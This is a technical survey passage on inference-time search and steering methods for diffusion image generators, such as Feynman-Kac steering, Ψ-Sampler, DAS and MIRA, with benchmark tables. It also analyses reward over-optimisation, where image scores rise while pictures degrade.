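ImageReward alone worked best on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts about specific colours, shapes and positions. It raised the score for colours from 0.769 to 0.830 and for spatial relations from 0.243 to 0.315. The spatial gain is surprising because ImageReward is poor at distinguishing left from right. However, it does detect missing objects, and an image that lacks an object also fails a test of that object's position. The aesthetic score was a poor guide for these prompts and lowered the score for textures from 0.629 to 0.583.

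Search can also make up for a smaller generator. PixArt-Σ, a smaller model than FLUX, matched it on CLIPScore and ImageReward when using search, with about 9% of the compute FLUX needs for one image. It also got a higher Gemini rating, 85.62 against 84.29. Only the Gemini rating is held out, since the search used the other scores. But the smaller model has to be fairly good already. On ImageNet, the smallest of three models did not match the larger ones even with search.

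### Copying promising images partway through

Best-of-N finishes every image, including those that are clearly going wrong halfway. Suppose 20% of half-finished images have the right composition, and 25% of those become striking pictures, for the same overall probability of 0.05. A program could run four images to the halfway point, pick one with the right composition if there is one, and finish it four times with different fresh noise. The chance of getting at least one striking picture would be (1 − 0.8⁴) × (1 − 0.75⁴), or 40%, compared with 19% for best-of-N with four images, which uses the same number of denoising steps.

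This depends on the program recognising the right composition in a half-finished image. If it picked one at random, the chance would fall to 0.2 × (1 − 0.75⁴), or 14%, which is worse than best-of-4. The four finished images would share one composition, so they would usually all fail.

Statisticians call this approach sequential Monte Carlo. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, apply it to diffusion models as Feynman-Kac steering, named after a formula for averages over weighted random paths. It runs as follows:

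1. Start k trajectories, called particles, from different starting noise.
2. Run a random sampler on each particle until the next checkpoint.
3. Compute x̂_0 for every particle and score it.
4. Turn the scores into weights, called potentials.
5. Draw k particles from the current ones, with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. This copies some particles and drops others.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the images are finished.

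Copies of a particle drift apart because the sampler adds different fresh noise to each. The method also works with black-box rewards.

### How the weights work

Many choices of weights are valid. The condition is that the weights along a complete trajectory multiply to exp(r(x_0)/α), the factor in the reward-tilted distribution. Write r_t for the score of x̂_0 at the current checkpoint and r_prev for its score at the previous one. The difference potential is

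G_t = exp((r_t − r_prev)/α)

If the score before the first checkpoint counts as zero, all the intermediate scores cancel in the product and leave exp(r(x_0)/α). The max potential uses the highest score that the particle has had so far:

G_t = exp(max(r_t, r_prev, …)/α)

Here the final weight must divide out all the earlier weights to satisfy the condition, but it cannot restore particles dropped in earlier rounds.

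As an example, take four particles at their second checkpoint, with α = 0.5:

| Particle | Previous score | Current score | Difference potential | Chance in each draw | Max potential | Chance in each draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.23 | 30% | 2.23 | 18% |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 16% | 6.05 | 48% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 9% | 2.72 | 22% |
| D | −0.4 | 0.2 | 3.32 | 45% | 1.49 | 12% |

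With the max potential, four draws might give B, B, C and A. D's trajectory then ends, and B continues as two copies.

The difference potential favours D, which has improved the most, even though B has a much higher score. B's score of 0.8 already made it more likely to be copied at the first checkpoint. The max potential favours B for its high score at every checkpoint, so it selects more strongly in practice.

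Singhal and colleagues point out another weakness of the difference potential. ImageReward scores stay between −2 and 2 in their experiments, so a particle that reaches 2 early cannot improve and gets low weights from then on. With four particles, the max potential had the highest average GenEval score on all four models they tested. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 it scored 0.540, compared with 0.526 for the difference potential and 0.499 for one based on the sum of all scores so far.

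As the number of particles grows, the samples approach the reward-tilted distribution under any valid potential, even if the intermediate scores are poor. Better scores reduce the number of particles needed. In a test on ImageNet classes that also used gradient guidance, four particles gave the right class an average probability of 0.59 when scored with an ordinary classifier on x̂_0, and 0.88 when scored with a classifier trained on noisy images.

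### Keeping a single winner at every step

Soft value-based decoding (SVDD) selects more aggressively. At each denoising step, it draws k continuations of the current noisy image, scores the clean image predicted from each, and chooses one continuation for the next step. Singhal and colleagues note that this amounts to best-of-k at every step as α approaches zero.

SVDD runs the network about as often as Feynman-Kac steering with k particles, but all its later candidates come from the one it selects at the first step, when x̂_0 is blurriest, so it has no other compositions to choose from later. Feynman-Kac steering can keep several compositions until the scores become more reliable. It also resamples at only a few checkpoints, which gives the particles time to diverge and requires fewer decoder and reward-model runs.

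### Steering compared with fine-tuned models

Singhal and colleagues steered four Stable Diffusion models with ImageReward. They used 100 denoising steps, the max potential and α = 0.1, and resampled with 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0 steps left. They compared the results with best-of-4 and with public fine-tuned versions of the same models. For steering and best-of-4, the scores below are for the image with the highest reward.

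| Model | Method | GenEval | ImageReward (target) | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | One image | 0.441 | 0.234 | 0.245 |
| | DDPO fine-tuning, one image | 0.437 | 0.263 | 0.241 |
| | Best-of-4 | 0.546 | 0.800 | 0.256 |
| | Four steered particles | 0.549 | 0.927 | 0.263 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One image | 0.448 | 0.187 | 0.245 |
| | DPO fine-tuning, one image | 0.467 | 0.343 | 0.255 |
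| | Best-of-4 | 0.524 | 0.737 | 0.265 |
| | Four steered particles | 0.546 | 0.898 | 0.263 |
| | DPO and four steered particles | 0.575 | 0.885 | 0.276 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | One image | 0.510 | 0.372 | 0.253 |
| | Best-of-4 | 0.617 | 0.888 | 0.263 |
| | Three steered particles | 0.599 | 0.864 | 0.265 |
| | Four steered particles | 0.629 | 1.006 | 0.268 |
| SDXL | One image | 0.557 | 0.871 | 0.289 |
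| | DPO fine-tuning, one image | 0.581 | 0.859 | 0.296 |
| | Best-of-4 | 0.635 | 1.236 | 0.296 |
| | Four steered particles | 0.649 | 1.298 | 0.302 |
| | DPO and four steered particles | 0.676 | 1.198 | 0.317 |

Steering the original model beat fine-tuning it in every case, and Singhal and colleagues report that two particles were enough on GenEval. But best-of-4 alone achieves 77% to 97% of steering's GenEval gain, depending on the model, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 its HPS score is slightly higher than steering's. The results therefore mainly support choosing among several images, with a smaller benefit from resampling during sampling.

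The table's results are weak evidence against fine-tuning because the fine-tuned models made one image per prompt, while the original models made four and kept the best. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one image takes 2.4 seconds and four steered particles take 8.1 seconds, so the fine-tuned model could have made three images in the same time. The table has no best-of-3 or best-of-4 result for any fine-tuned model.

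The fine-tuning also had goals other than raising GenEval scores. The DPO models learned from general human choices between images, and the DDPO model learned from a vision-language model's judgement of prompt alignment. Training on GenEval-style checks can raise the scores much more, as the Flow-GRPO results show. The models compared are also old, the newest being SDXL from 2023, and better generators leave less room for improvement on GenEval.

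Reporting only the best of the four steered particles, rather than their average, barely changes the GenEval score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.546 versus 0.540). This is partly because the four images are often very similar.

With ImageReward as the target on Stable Diffusion 1.5, gradient guidance took 20 seconds and reached a GenEval score of 0.45 and an ImageReward score of 0.668. Steering scored higher on both and took only 8.1 seconds. Using the gradient to push each of the four particles raised the scores to 0.56 and 1.290, but took 55 seconds.

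With four steered particles, Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.9 billion parameters) beat a single image from SDXL (2.6 billion) on GenEval and ImageReward, but scored lower on HPS, at 0.268 against 0.289. Steering took 17.4 seconds on a single A100, while SDXL took 11.5 seconds. Singhal and colleagues describe steering as faster, based on its time of 9.1 seconds with two GPUs working in parallel.

Steering models already fine-tuned with DPO gave the highest GenEval and HPS scores in the table for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. ImageReward, the score that steering was meant to raise, was a little lower than when steering the original models. Ma and colleagues got a similar result with random search on a DPO version of SDXL. DPO alone raised PickScore from 22.39 to 22.54, and adding a search that used PickScore raised it to 23.54.

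A later experiment casts doubt on the benefit of resampling itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, ran best-of-N and Feynman-Kac steering on Stable Diffusion 1.5, also with 100 steps and ImageReward as the target. Best-of-N won on all three scores:

| Method | GenEval | ImageReward (target) | HPS |
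|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.428 | 0.233 | 0.246 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.599 | 0.750 | 0.267 |
| Four steered particles | 0.553 | 0.718 | 0.261 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.670 | 0.945 | 0.276 |
| Eight steered particles | 0.630 | 0.930 | 0.270 |

Both methods were baselines for a third one, so neither had an obvious advantage in the set-up. A slightly different resampling schedule or choice of potential may explain the reversal. It could also have occurred if x̂_0 was often a poor guide at the early checkpoints, because resampling would then discard good particles. At these small particle counts, steering may not beat best-of-N, so both need to be tested on the model and reward in question.

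### When one particle's copies take over

Resampling reduces variety even when the reward doesn't affect the weights. If four particles have equal weights, four random draws with replacement pick an average of 2.7 different ones. Unequal weights make the loss much larger. In the four-particle example with the max potential, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 raises B's chance of being picked in each draw from 48% to 97%. There is then a 90% chance that all four new particles are copies of B.

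Singhal and colleagues measured variety by the average squared distance between the CLIP vectors of images for the same prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, four independent images scored 0.312, while four images steered with the difference potential and α = 0.1 scored 0.104. Raising α to 0.5 roughly doubled the variety on all four models and kept between 59% and 85% of the improvement in GenEval.

This loss of diversity matters for services that show users four pictures to choose from, but it matters little to someone who wants a single good image. It can also lower quality, because once the particles are nearly identical, the sampler can't recover from a bad early choice.

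A common safeguard is to resample only when the weights have become very uneven. This is usually measured by the effective sample size, 1/Σp_i², where p_i is the probability of drawing particle i. With the max potential, the effective sample size in the example is 3.05 at α = 0.5 and 1.05 at α = 0.1. Samplers typically resample when it falls below half the number of particles, which here happens only at α = 0.1. Singhal and colleagues describe the opposite rule, skipping resampling when the effective sample size is low. That also preserves variety, but it turns off the steering when the scores differ most.

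Copies made later have less time to diverge, so the number and timing of the steps also matter. Singhal and colleagues got more varied images with 200 denoising steps than with 100.

### Starting from better noise

Resampling only copies existing particles, so it helps little if none of them starts near a high-reward image. *Ψ-Sampler* (Yoon, Min and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses half of the computation to choose the starting noise. It draws this noise from a reward-tilted version of the usual Gaussian, with probability proportional to p(x_T) · exp(r(x̂_0)/α). This suits distilled models such as recent versions of FLUX, whose predicted clean image is fairly clear from the first step.

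Sampling from this distribution is hard because FLUX's starting noise has 65,536 numbers. Ψ-Sampler uses a Markov chain, which repeatedly proposes a change to the noise and then accepts or rejects it:

x′ = ρ · x + √(1 − ρ²) · (z + (√h / 2) · ∇r(x̂_0)/α)

Here x is the current noise, z is fresh Gaussian noise, and h is the step size, which determines ρ. With h = 0.5, ρ is 0.78, so each proposal keeps 0.78 times the old noise and adds 0.63 times the new. The squares of these two numbers add to one, so without the reward term the result would still be standard Gaussian noise. A more common kind of proposal lacks this property, and with so many dimensions the chain rejects nearly all larger steps of that kind.

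Yoon and colleagues tested the method on FLUX with three tasks: placing objects in given boxes, drawing a given number of objects, and raising the aesthetic score. The main baseline was TDS, a sequential Monte Carlo method that also pushes each particle along the reward's gradient. Top-K-of-N draws many starting arrays and keeps those with the best predicted images. All three methods used the same number of network evaluations.

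| Method | Overlap with boxes (held out) | Average counting error (held out) | Exact counts (held out) | Aesthetic score (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDS | 0.402 | 5.3 | 27.5% | 6.85 |
| Top-K-of-N, then TDS | 0.427 | 3.7 | 12.5% | 6.88 |
| Ψ-Sampler | 0.471 | 2.9 | 32.5% | 7.01 |

Ψ-Sampler also beat DAS, a variant of TDS that phases in the reward gradually, on all three targets. The counting scores of 32.5% and 27.5% are consistent with a test of only 40 prompts, where the difference would be two images. Ψ-Sampler's lower average error is more convincing. Unlike Feynman-Kac steering, Ψ-Sampler needs a reward with a gradient.

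A Markov chain that moves in small steps can get stuck. For example, if two of four objects are in the right boxes, almost any small change makes the layout worse, even though a very different layout would be better. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) addresses this with PATHS, which runs four chains at different temperatures. The coldest uses the real α, and the others use larger values, such as 2α, 4α and 8α. The hot chains respond less to the reward, so they move freely between layouts, while the cold chain refines a good one.

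Every few steps, neighbouring chains may swap their noise. The probability of a swap between chains at temperatures α and 2α is

min(1, exp((r_hot − r_cold) / (2α)))

If the hot chain has found the better noise, the swap always happens. If the hot chain's reward is lower by 0.1 and α = 0.1, the swap happens 61% of the time. Good layouts therefore tend to move to the cold chain, which supplies the starting particles for ordinary sequential Monte Carlo.

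With FLUX.1-schnell and 1,000 reward evaluations per image, PATHS had the best overall results on both box placement and counting. Its average counting error, measured with the target reward, was 1.34, compared with 1.61 for the best of four separate cold chains, so the gain doesn't come just from running four chains. Its lead on held-out box overlap was smaller, at 0.366 against 0.355.

The results for subsets of prompts are mixed. TDS had a higher held-out overlap than PATHS on complex layouts (0.287 against 0.274), and Ψ-Sampler made smaller errors than PATHS on simple counts. Overall, Ψ-Sampler did worse than TDS on both tasks, with a box overlap of 0.325 against 0.348 and a counting error of 2.41 against 2.08, which contradicts the results of Yoon and colleagues. Both teams used few prompts, with only 50 layouts and 60 counting prompts in the PATHS experiment, so the benefit of better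 starting noise is plausible but not yet well measured.

### Learning to propose better steps

In Feynman-Kac steering, the diffusion model proposes each step without using the reward, and resampling then corrects the result. Wang and colleagues instead train a small network, called a twisting function, to shift the proposals toward promising images. The perfect twisting function is exp(v_t(x_t)/α), where v_t is the soft value. With it, every particle would have the same weight and resampling would be unnecessary.

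TRI-TSMC alternates between generating particles and training the twisting function on them, giving more weight to the better trajectories. If one trajectory has nearly all the weight, the network learns to imitate that single example. TRI-TSMC prevents this with a trust region, a limit on the KL divergence between one round's distribution and the target for the next. It enforces this limit by raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, for example, a trajectory with 100 times the weight of another counts only 10 times as much.

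On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRI-TSMC with two rounds of four particles scored 0.979 on ImageReward, the target reward, compared with 0.945 for best-of-8, which used the same number of trajectories. Best-of-8 did better on both held-out measures, scoring 0.670 against 0.601 on GenEval and 0.276 against 0.270 on HPS.

### Pruning and backtracking

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, treat the possible continuations of a noisy image as branches of a tree. Breadth-first search explores many branches at once. One version copies each particle in proportion to its score, much like Feynman-Kac steering but without the random draws. The other only prunes, so no particle ever has more than one continuation.

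Pruning suits deterministic samplers, in which copies of a particle would all produce the same image. It also allows more starting points. With 30 steps, a program could run eight particles for ten steps, the best four for the next ten and the best two for the last ten. That takes 140 denoising steps, compared with 240 for best-of-8. In tests on ImageNet classes, pruning and copying both needed less compute than best-of-N. Pruning did better when little compute was available, and copying did better when there was more.

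Depth-first search works on a single image. It denoises until the score of x̂_0 falls below a threshold for that step, then adds noise to return to an earlier level and tries again. A cap on the number of retries limits the time. Images for easy prompts pass the thresholds quickly, so most of the extra computation goes to hard prompts without anyone labeling them by difficulty, whereas best-of-N uses the same amount of computation on every prompt.

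Zhang and colleagues tested depth-first search with SSD-1B, a compressed version of SDXL, on five sets of 300 prompts about attributes and relations. It consistently beat best-of-N and needed up to half as much compute. However, the search used the same automatic checks that the benchmark uses for its final scores, so the experiment shows that backtracking finds high-scoring images efficiently, but not that people would see an improvement. Unlike best-of-N, the search also requires tuning thresholds.

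### Deciding which steps deserve more candidates

Most of these methods spread their candidates evenly over the denoising steps or use a fixed set of checkpoints. Cao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories*, work out how to divide a fixed budget. At each step, their sampler draws K candidates for the fresh noise, scores the resulting x̂_0 and keeps the best. For small steps, the expected gain is approximately

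s_t · a_K

The sensitivity s_t measures how much the choice of noise at step t affects the score, and a_K is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For one to four candidates, a_K is 0, 0.56, 0.85 and 1.03. Each extra candidate at a step adds less than the one before, so the best plan gives each new candidate to the step where it adds the most.

Suppose two steps have sensitivities of 3 and 1 and share a budget of six candidates. Using three candidates at each step gives a total expected gain of 3.39. Using four at the more sensitive step and two at the other gives 3.65, about 8% more for the same computation. If the sensitivities were equal, an even split would be best.

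The sensitive steps differ between families of models, so a schedule made for one may not suit another. Sensitivity also varies between prompts, but adapting the schedule during generation is risky because the sampler must allocate compute to each step without information about how much later steps would benefit. Cao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any adaptive schedule falls short of the best one by an amount proportional to the number of steps. Their algorithm, GAINS, therefore plans the schedule in advance and makes only limited adjustments during generation.

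On three families of samplers, GAINS matched the quality of an even schedule with 20% to 50% fewer network evaluations. The rewards in these experiments include average brightness and compressed file size, which are easy to measure and more often meaningful on a blurred x̂_0 than a human-preference score is. The reduction could be smaller for preference scores, particularly if the most sensitive steps come early, when those scores are least reliable.

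## When the reward rises and the image gets worse

Reward-guided methods rely on higher scores meaning better images. This usually holds for modest gains in score, but strong enough optimisation can keep raising the score while producing images that people like less, a problem called reward hacking or reward over-optimisation.

### Missing flies and black pictures

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples from Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which follows the reward's gradient to adjust a sampler's noise. With the LAION aesthetic score as the reward and a prompt for a fly, DNO produced a high-scoring picture with no fly. With darkness as the reward, it made an almost completely black picture without the white cat the prompt asked for. With small file size as the reward, pictures of a blue pig and a yellow rabbit faded until they were nearly blank.

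The darkness score is accurate, because a black picture is as dark as possible, but it doesn't measure anything else the user wanted. The aesthetic score doesn't take the prompt into account either, and it can also be wrong about beauty, because the ratings it learned from provide little information about unfamiliar kinds of image. The predictor is linear, so the score keeps rising as the image's CLIP vector turns toward one particular direction, even if nobody rated an image in that region. DNO raised the average score of Stable Diffusion 1.5's animal pictures from 5.37 to 9.04. The best of 50 ordinary pictures averaged only 6.11, so DNO went far beyond the model's usual range.

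Scoring errors matter for ordinary images too, but they do less harm. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 images then scores, on average, 3.55 above the mean. Half of that gain is error, and the other half, 1.77, is a real improvement in quality. Errors do more harm when a method can search for images on which the scorer is badly wrong. Following the score's gradient leads directly to such images if the error grows faster than the quality.

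### How far each method can push

Best-of-N always returns one of N ordinary samples, so it can't make any image more than N times as likely as it is in a single sample. If a model generates a nearly black picture once in a million samples, best-of-50 returns one at most once in 20,000 runs.

Ma and colleagues make a similar argument about their search methods, which don't change the model's weights and so choose among images the model already generates. When they used a combination of scores to search 64 FLUX.1-dev candidates per prompt, Gemini's rating for visual quality rose slightly, from 93.0 to 93.6, and its rating for internal consistency stayed at 97.0. Its ratings for originality and accuracy to the prompt rose more.

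Selecting during generation loosens the limit. A sampler that keeps the best of four continuations can make each step up to four times as likely. Over 50 steps, it can make the whole trajectory up to 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely. The sampler can therefore reach images that the model would almost never generate on its own, even though the model proposes every step.

Gradient-based methods lack even that restriction. Gradient guidance can move x_t to a place the model would not have proposed, and noise optimisation can find starting noise that a random draw would practically never produce. Fine-tuning can move the output just as far from what the original model would produce, and it changes the images for every prompt.

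### Verifier hacking

The limit on best-of-N applies to single images and doesn't preserve variety across a set of images. In ImageNet experiments, Ma and colleagues generated many candidates for each image and kept the one a classifier recognised most confidently. As they searched more, the Inception Score kept rising, but FID eventually got worse.

To find out why, Ma and colleagues measured precision, roughly the share of generated images that look like real ones, and recall, the share of real images that the generated set covers. Precision rose while recall fell. The classifier scores each image separately, so it doesn't penalize repetition. If it is most confident about huskies that face the camera, the search will return one every time. Ma and colleagues count this as verifier hacking, as they do the drop in one score when a search targets another.

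One remedy is to score the whole set of images together. Ma and colleagues chose each new image to bring the set's statistics closer to those of real photographs, and FID improved steadily. This was only a proof of concept, because the search used the same measure as the final evaluation.

Another remedy is to average the ranks from three scorers. This ensemble did best on general text prompts, but it did worse than ImageReward alone in all six categories of T2I-CompBench. Ma and colleagues blame the aesthetic score, one of the three, which ignores the prompt. An extra scorer therefore helps only if it measures something relevant to the task.

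Researchers have found the same pattern in autoregressive image models, which build a picture piece by piece instead of denoising it. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) compared eight scorers, and each did best on its own measure. An ensemble of all eight usually came second on each measure and had the best average rank, which is partly expected because it was optimising all the scores that went into the ranking. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) reports the least reward hacking on compositional prompts with ImageReward and LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model.

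### MIRA

Zhai and colleagues argue that limits on the noise cannot prevent reward hacking, because a small change in the noise can produce a very different image. They illustrate this with pictures and with a simple model in which each step multiplies the current value by θ and adds fresh noise:

x_{t−1} = θ · x_t + ε_t

After T steps, a difference between two starting values has grown by a factor of θ^T. With θ = 1.1 and 50 steps, a difference of 0.01 becomes 1.17.

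But the fresh noise also grows. If its standard deviation is 1, the KL divergence between the two sets of possible outcomes is only about 0.00001. It becomes large only if θ is very large, so the pictures are better evidence than the proof. The proof also concerns the distance between two noise arrays, whereas DNO's penalty measures whether the noise still looks Gaussian.

Their method, MIRA, runs the same loop as DNO but penalises a change in the images. It minimises

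−r(x_0) + β · (S_0 − S)

where S = Σ σ_t² · ‖s(x_t)‖². Here s(x_t) is the network's predicted noise divided by −√(1 − a_t), σ_t is the noise strength at step t, and β sets the strength of the penalty. S_0 is the same sum for the run with the original noise. Zhai and colleagues derive S_0 − S as an approximate upper bound on the KL divergence between the images from the new noise and those from the old.

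The approximation is rough. Each run produces a single total, so two completely different pictures can have the same S and no penalty. Unlike a KL divergence, S_0 − S can also be negative, and the penalty then becomes a bonus.

MIRA nevertheless kept its images much closer to the original model's than DNO did. Zhai and colleagues compared each method's animal pictures with 900 from unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 using CMMD, which measures the distance between two sets of images based on their CLIP vectors. The distance was 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for DNO.

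The table shows results for animal prompts with the aesthetic score as the target. For the last column, GPT-4o, a vision-language model, chose between each method's image and one from unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | CLIPScore (held out) | GPT-4o preferred it to the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO fine-tuning | 5.62 | 24.9 | 51% |
| Diffusion-DPO fine-tuning | 5.93 | 25.3 | 49% |
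| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 56% |
| DNO | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60% |

DNO had by far the highest reward but the worst results on the other two measures. MIRA did best on those two measures, but it raised the reward by only 0.28, less than best-of-50 did in a third of the time. Best-of-50 also reached higher HPS v2 and PickScore values than MIRA when those scores were the targets.

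People also preferred MIRA to DNO. One hundred anonymous volunteers saw pairs of images in random order, along with the prompt, and could choose neither. They favoured MIRA in 80.3% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. On SDXL, MIRA won only 55.75% of comparisons with DNO. On SDXL-Turbo, it won 63.35% against ReNO, a similar method for one-step generators. The SDXL and SDXL-Turbo tests both used HPS v2 as the reward, which takes the prompt into account, so an image gains less from dropping the subject.

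It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from MIRA's particular penalty. Stopping DNO early also gives a modest reward. Comparing people's preferences between MIRA and early-stopped DNO at equal reward scores would show whether the penalty does more than slow the optimisation.

Most of the other comparisons use GPT-4o as the judge, with instructions to prefer natural lighting and to avoid oversaturated colours and images that are completely black or white. These instructions are reasonable, but they partly describe DNO's faults, which makes the judge less neutral.

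When every method had the same amount of time, MIRA's lead on the aesthetic task mostly disappeared. GPT-4o preferred it to best-of-50 on 53% of the 45 prompts (24 wins) and to Feynman-Kac steering on 58% (26 wins), but to DAS on only 38% (17 wins). None of these results is clearly different from an even split. MIRA still won at least 73% of comparisons with these methods when the reward was darkness or brightness, the easiest rewards to hack.

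### DAS

DAS (Diffusion Alignment as Sampling) tries to get a high reward without hacking by sampling from the reward-tilted distribution. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, build it on sequential Monte Carlo, which copies promising particles and drops others. They add tempering, which phases in the reward gradually. At noise level t, the particles aim for

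p(x_t) · exp(λ_t · r(x̂_0)/α)

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The factor λ_t starts at 0 and ends at 1. After k steps it is (1 + γ)^k − 1, up to that maximum. With 100 steps and the usual γ of 0.008, λ_t is 0.49 halfway through and reaches 1 after 87 steps. The reward therefore has little influence early on, when x̂_0 is blurry and the scorer is least reliable.

At each step, DAS also pushes every particle along the reward's gradient, with a strength proportional to λ_t/α. The resampling weights then correct for the push:

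w = p(x_{t−1} | x_t) / m(x_{t−1} | x_t) · exp((new tempered reward − old tempered reward)/α)

The tempered reward is λ_t · r(x̂_0), p is the probability of the step under the original model, and m is its probability with the gradient's push. If a particle lands somewhere that was likely only because of the push, the first factor, p/m, lowers its weight. This limits the gradient's influence, which ordinary gradient guidance does not do.

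Kim, Kim and Park compared DAS on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with fine-tuning methods such as DDPO and AlignProp, and with the gradient methods DPS, FreeDoM and MPGD. Fine-tuning generally reached high target rewards but lost variety and did poorly on held-out rewards. The gradient methods preserved variety and held-out rewards but raised the target much less. DAS matched or beat fine-tuning on the target while keeping held-out rewards and variety high. When PickScore was the target, DAS raised it from 0.220 to 0.256 (22.0 to 25.6 on the scale used elsewhere) and raised ImageReward from 0.41 to 1.06. The average perceptual difference between images, measured with a network called LPIPS, fell only from 0.66 to 0.65.

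A second experiment limited each method to scoring 1,024 images with the aesthetic predictor. Each method trained a substitute scorer on the results. SEIKO then fine-tuned the image model against the substitute, while DAS used it to guide sampling. Both accounted for the substitute's uncertainty in the same two ways, UCB and bootstrap.

| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | HPS v2 (held out) | ImageReward (held out) | Variety (LPIPS) |
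|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO, UCB | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 6.51 | 0.25 | −1.01 | 0.49 |
| DAS, UCB | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| DAS, bootstrap | 6.73 | 0.28 | 1.27 | 0.65 |

DAS reached a similar aesthetic score, the target reward, so it did not avoid reward hacking just by optimising less. Its held-out scores were much better and its images were more varied.

### Does sampling from a distribution prevent over-optimisation?

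Kim, Kim and Park attribute these results to sampling from a distribution instead of maximising a score. In simple examples with several separate clusters of good outcomes, DAS found every cluster, while fine-tuning found only some, even with a KL penalty. They say fine-tuning misses clusters because the KL divergence it minimises penalises this only weakly. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) gives the same explanation and adds a second cause, unreliable gradients from the reward model.

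This explains a loss of variety fairly well, but fine-tuning with a KL penalty and DAS would ideally both produce the same reward-tilted distribution. They differ in how they fall short of it.

The experiments also used temperatures so low that even exact sampling would give extreme results. For the aesthetic score, α was 0.01, so scoring 0.1 points higher multiplies an image's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. For PickScore, α was 0.0001, and scoring 0.001 higher has the same effect. An exact sample would almost always be one of the highest-scoring images the model could make, including any that exploit the scorer. Kim, Kim and Park gave AlignProp's KL penalty the same strength, so the penalty's failure to help is weak evidence about stronger penalties.

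In their own test, Sequential Monte Carlo without tempering also over-optimised, even with 32 particles, and its ImageReward score was low. With tempering, four or eight particles were enough for high scores on both the target reward and ImageReward. They prove that tempering never raises an upper bound on the sampling error, though the actual error need not follow the bound.

DAS therefore resists reward hacking in practice, probably because it applies the reward weakly at first, uses few particles and gives less weight to unlikely steps. Targeting a distribution is not enough on its own to prevent hacking when α is this small.

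### Causes and remedies from 2026

Work on fine-tuning has clarified the causes of reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined rewards for beauty, human preference and consistency with the prompt. In every setting, hacking led to images with unrealistic artefacts that still scored highly. Adding the paper's ArtifactReward, which gives higher scores to images without such artefacts, made the results more realistic in several training set-ups.

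Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, propose two causes. One is that the highest score a good image can reach differs from prompt to prompt, while training typically uses the same target for all of them:

loss = C − Σ w_k · R_k

Here R_k are the rewards, w_k their weights and C a constant. The constant does not affect the gradient, so it cannot cause hacking. The more likely cause is that the loss keeps falling as the score rises, even when an image is already as good as its prompt allows.

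The other proposed cause is weak scorers. On two sets of human choices, CLIP predicted 60% correctly, HPS 73%, and two newer scorers, ICT and HP, about 88%. ICT and one of the two datasets come from earlier work by Ba and others, which may favour ICT. When Ba and colleagues trained a model on CLIP alone, the scores changed as follows:

| Scorer | After 200 steps | After 300 steps | After 400 steps |
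|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (target) | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Nearly half of the CLIP gain came with almost no drop in the preference scores. The last 100 steps added only 0.7 points to the CLIP gain, while HP fell by another 3.4. This is a good reason to stop early, as long as someone is tracking a score other than the target.

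Ba and colleagues instead set a separate target for each prompt. They generate a batch of candidates, keep those that no other candidate beats on every reward, and train the model to move its weaker images toward these. They use a vision-language model to detect early signs of collapse. If there are any, training drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. People preferred the results nearly 80% of the time. A similar target might help noise optimisation, which could stop once it reaches the best score among a few dozen ordinary images for the same prompt.

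### What a sound evaluation needs

A held-out reward should differ substantially from the target reward. ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 all learned from similar human choices, so the same features of an image could raise all three scores. An object detector or a set of questions about the prompt provides a more independent check. Any held-out score also stops being independent if researchers use it to choose α or when to stop.

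The average reward can rise even when some images get worse. If nine images gain 0.1 and the tenth loses 0.5, the average still rises by 0.04. Ba and colleagues therefore count the images that improve on every reward and those that get worse on every reward. Their method improved 48% of images on two rewards together but only 17% on all four. For comparison, if four independent scores each had an even chance of rising, about 6% of images would improve on all of them.

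Human judges need to see the prompt, or they may prefer a beautiful picture of the wrong thing. The study should include enough prompts to distinguish a real preference from chance. With 45 prompts and one vote on each, a method needs about 30 wins before the result is unlikely to be chance. A vision-language model can judge many more pairs, but researchers should check its judgments against people's and avoid instructions that describe one method's weaknesses.

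Assessing diversity requires several images per prompt and preferably more than one measure, because measures can disagree. When Kim, Kim and Park optimised for small files, the diversity of DDPO's images rose from 39.8 to 41.1 on a measure based on CLIP vectors but fell from 0.66 to 0.62 on LPIPS.

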